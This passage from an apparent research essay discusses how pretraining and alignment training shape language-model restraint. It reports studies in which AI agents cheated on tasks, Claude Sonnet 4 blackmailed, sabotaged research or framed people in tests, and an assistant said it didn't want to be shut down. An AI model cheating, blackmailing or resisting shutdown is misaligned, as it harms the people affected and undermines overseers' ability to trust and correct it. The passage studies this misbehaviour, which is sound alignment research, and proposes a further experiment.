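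Training on human text does little to determine how a model behaves, as *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) illustrates. The paper gave AI agents a chance to cheat on a task. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini cheated nearly every time. DeepSeek cheated in 78% of runs when the other agent sent no message, 98% after a message from an agent that had cheated, and 45% after one from an honest agent. All these models had learned from large amounts of human writing, so differences in later training probably explain much of the variation between them.

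But the Assistant isn't independent of the people in the training text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) hypothesizes that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, and that it inherits whatever values those fragments contain. Some evidence supports such a link. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for character traits in one model's internal activity within the first 0.22% of its pretraining, and these directions could still steer the post-trained version. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), after further training on stories about human characters, the Assistant sometimes took on their traits, and in one case it said that it didn't want to be shut down. Post-training can therefore separate how a model behaves from how it expects people to behave, but perhaps not completely.

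### Training on cases and training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of teaching restraint to Claude Sonnet 4. In tests, they gave the model a goal and a chance to pursue it by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often, on average, it did so after different kinds of further training.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
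|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases, with more ethical reasoning in the AI's answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More cases with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

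In the advice conversations, the user has the dilemma and the AI takes no action. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests. It also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader set of audits. Direct training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. So something in the advice improved behaviour more widely than copying good conduct did.

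Kutasov and colleagues think that explaining why some actions are better than others was the important part of the training, which is plausible. Claude wrote the training conversations by drafting an answer and then rewriting it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no further training, so the advice format alone achieved little. But rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. A model could also learn to write ethical explanations as another copied behaviour, although that would make it harder to explain why its actions improved in such different situations.

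The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training by trial and error. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. They included the characters' reasons and feelings, which a record of conduct alone leaves out.

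Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, was less hopeful seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most obvious kind of training had narrow effects, and who ran most of their experiments on older, smaller models. They don't claim that their better methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

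Neither account settles what pretraining alone teaches about restraint. Three million tokens is very little text for a language model, but it might have been enough because the model had already learned human motives from pretraining and only had to apply them to the Assistant, or because the new conversations taught a simple rule that happened to be widely useful. The results in the table fit both explanations. The tests also kept the AI's incentives roughly fixed. Nobody compared a version in which blackmail would bring punishment with one in which it wouldn't, so we can't tell from the results whether the model's restraint depended on the prospect of punishment.

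The misbehaviour may have come from copying fictional AIs rather than from a model of people. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the tests as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it with the behaviour that science fiction leads readers to expect of an AI. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

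### A direct test

A more direct experiment would vary only the incentives for restraint and compare a base model's predictions with what people do. Suppose each participant can take money from a group's fund. In one version the other members can fine anyone who takes it, and in a second they can't. In a third there are no fines, but the participant needs the others' votes to receive a bonus later. The sum and the harm to the group are the same in all three. Random assignment ensures that participants in the three versions are, on average, equally prone to guilt.

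The base model would read the record of a session up to the participant's choice, and the experimenter would note the probability it gives to taking the money. What matters is how far this probability moves when the fines disappear, compared with how far people's behaviour moves:

r = (change in the model's prediction) / (change in people's behaviour).

The table uses invented numbers to show how to read r. In this example, people take the money 20% of the time with fines and 50% of the time without them.

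| Predictor | With fines | Without fines | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the usual conduct | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Weighs costs and motives as people do | 20% | 50% | 1 |
| Leaves out guilt and habit | 20% | 95% | 2.5 |

A learned association between theft and the absence of punishment could also produce a value near 1. The experimenter should therefore use an invented rule to announce that there are no fines, as in the earlier green lamp example. The rule might be that a blue token cancels the fines. If some participants hold the token without knowing what it does, neither their behaviour nor the model's prediction should change. The experimenter could then offer the money to a post-trained version of the same model, to see whether its choices match its predictions about people.

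*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. The researchers had a language model simulate public-goods games, in which each player decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits the whole group. The games varied in 14 ways, including whether players could punish one another. The researchers compared the simulated groups' earnings with those of real groups in 250 games played under new designs. On their scale, 0 is as accurate as an uninformed guess and 100 is as accurate as a second sample of people would be.

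The simulation scored −1.0 when the prompt gave only the rules and the state of the game. It scored 65.5 when the prompt also gave each simulated player a profile of how sharply an earlier participant had cut contributions after others behaved badly. Profiles with every available trait did no better, at 62.5. As in Manning and Horton's money games, the model did much better once the prompt included information about how people respond to one another.

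These scores don't show whether the model recomputed when punishment disappeared. They average over all the new designs. Na and colleagues also took profiles only from earlier games with the same rules on punishment, so a profile could already reflect how people behave when others can punish them. The human data would suit the proposed test better, because the original experimenters assigned punishment separately from the other 13 features. A researcher could take a base model trained before the data were released, give it the same games with and without punishment but no profiles, and compare the predicted change in contributions with the real one.
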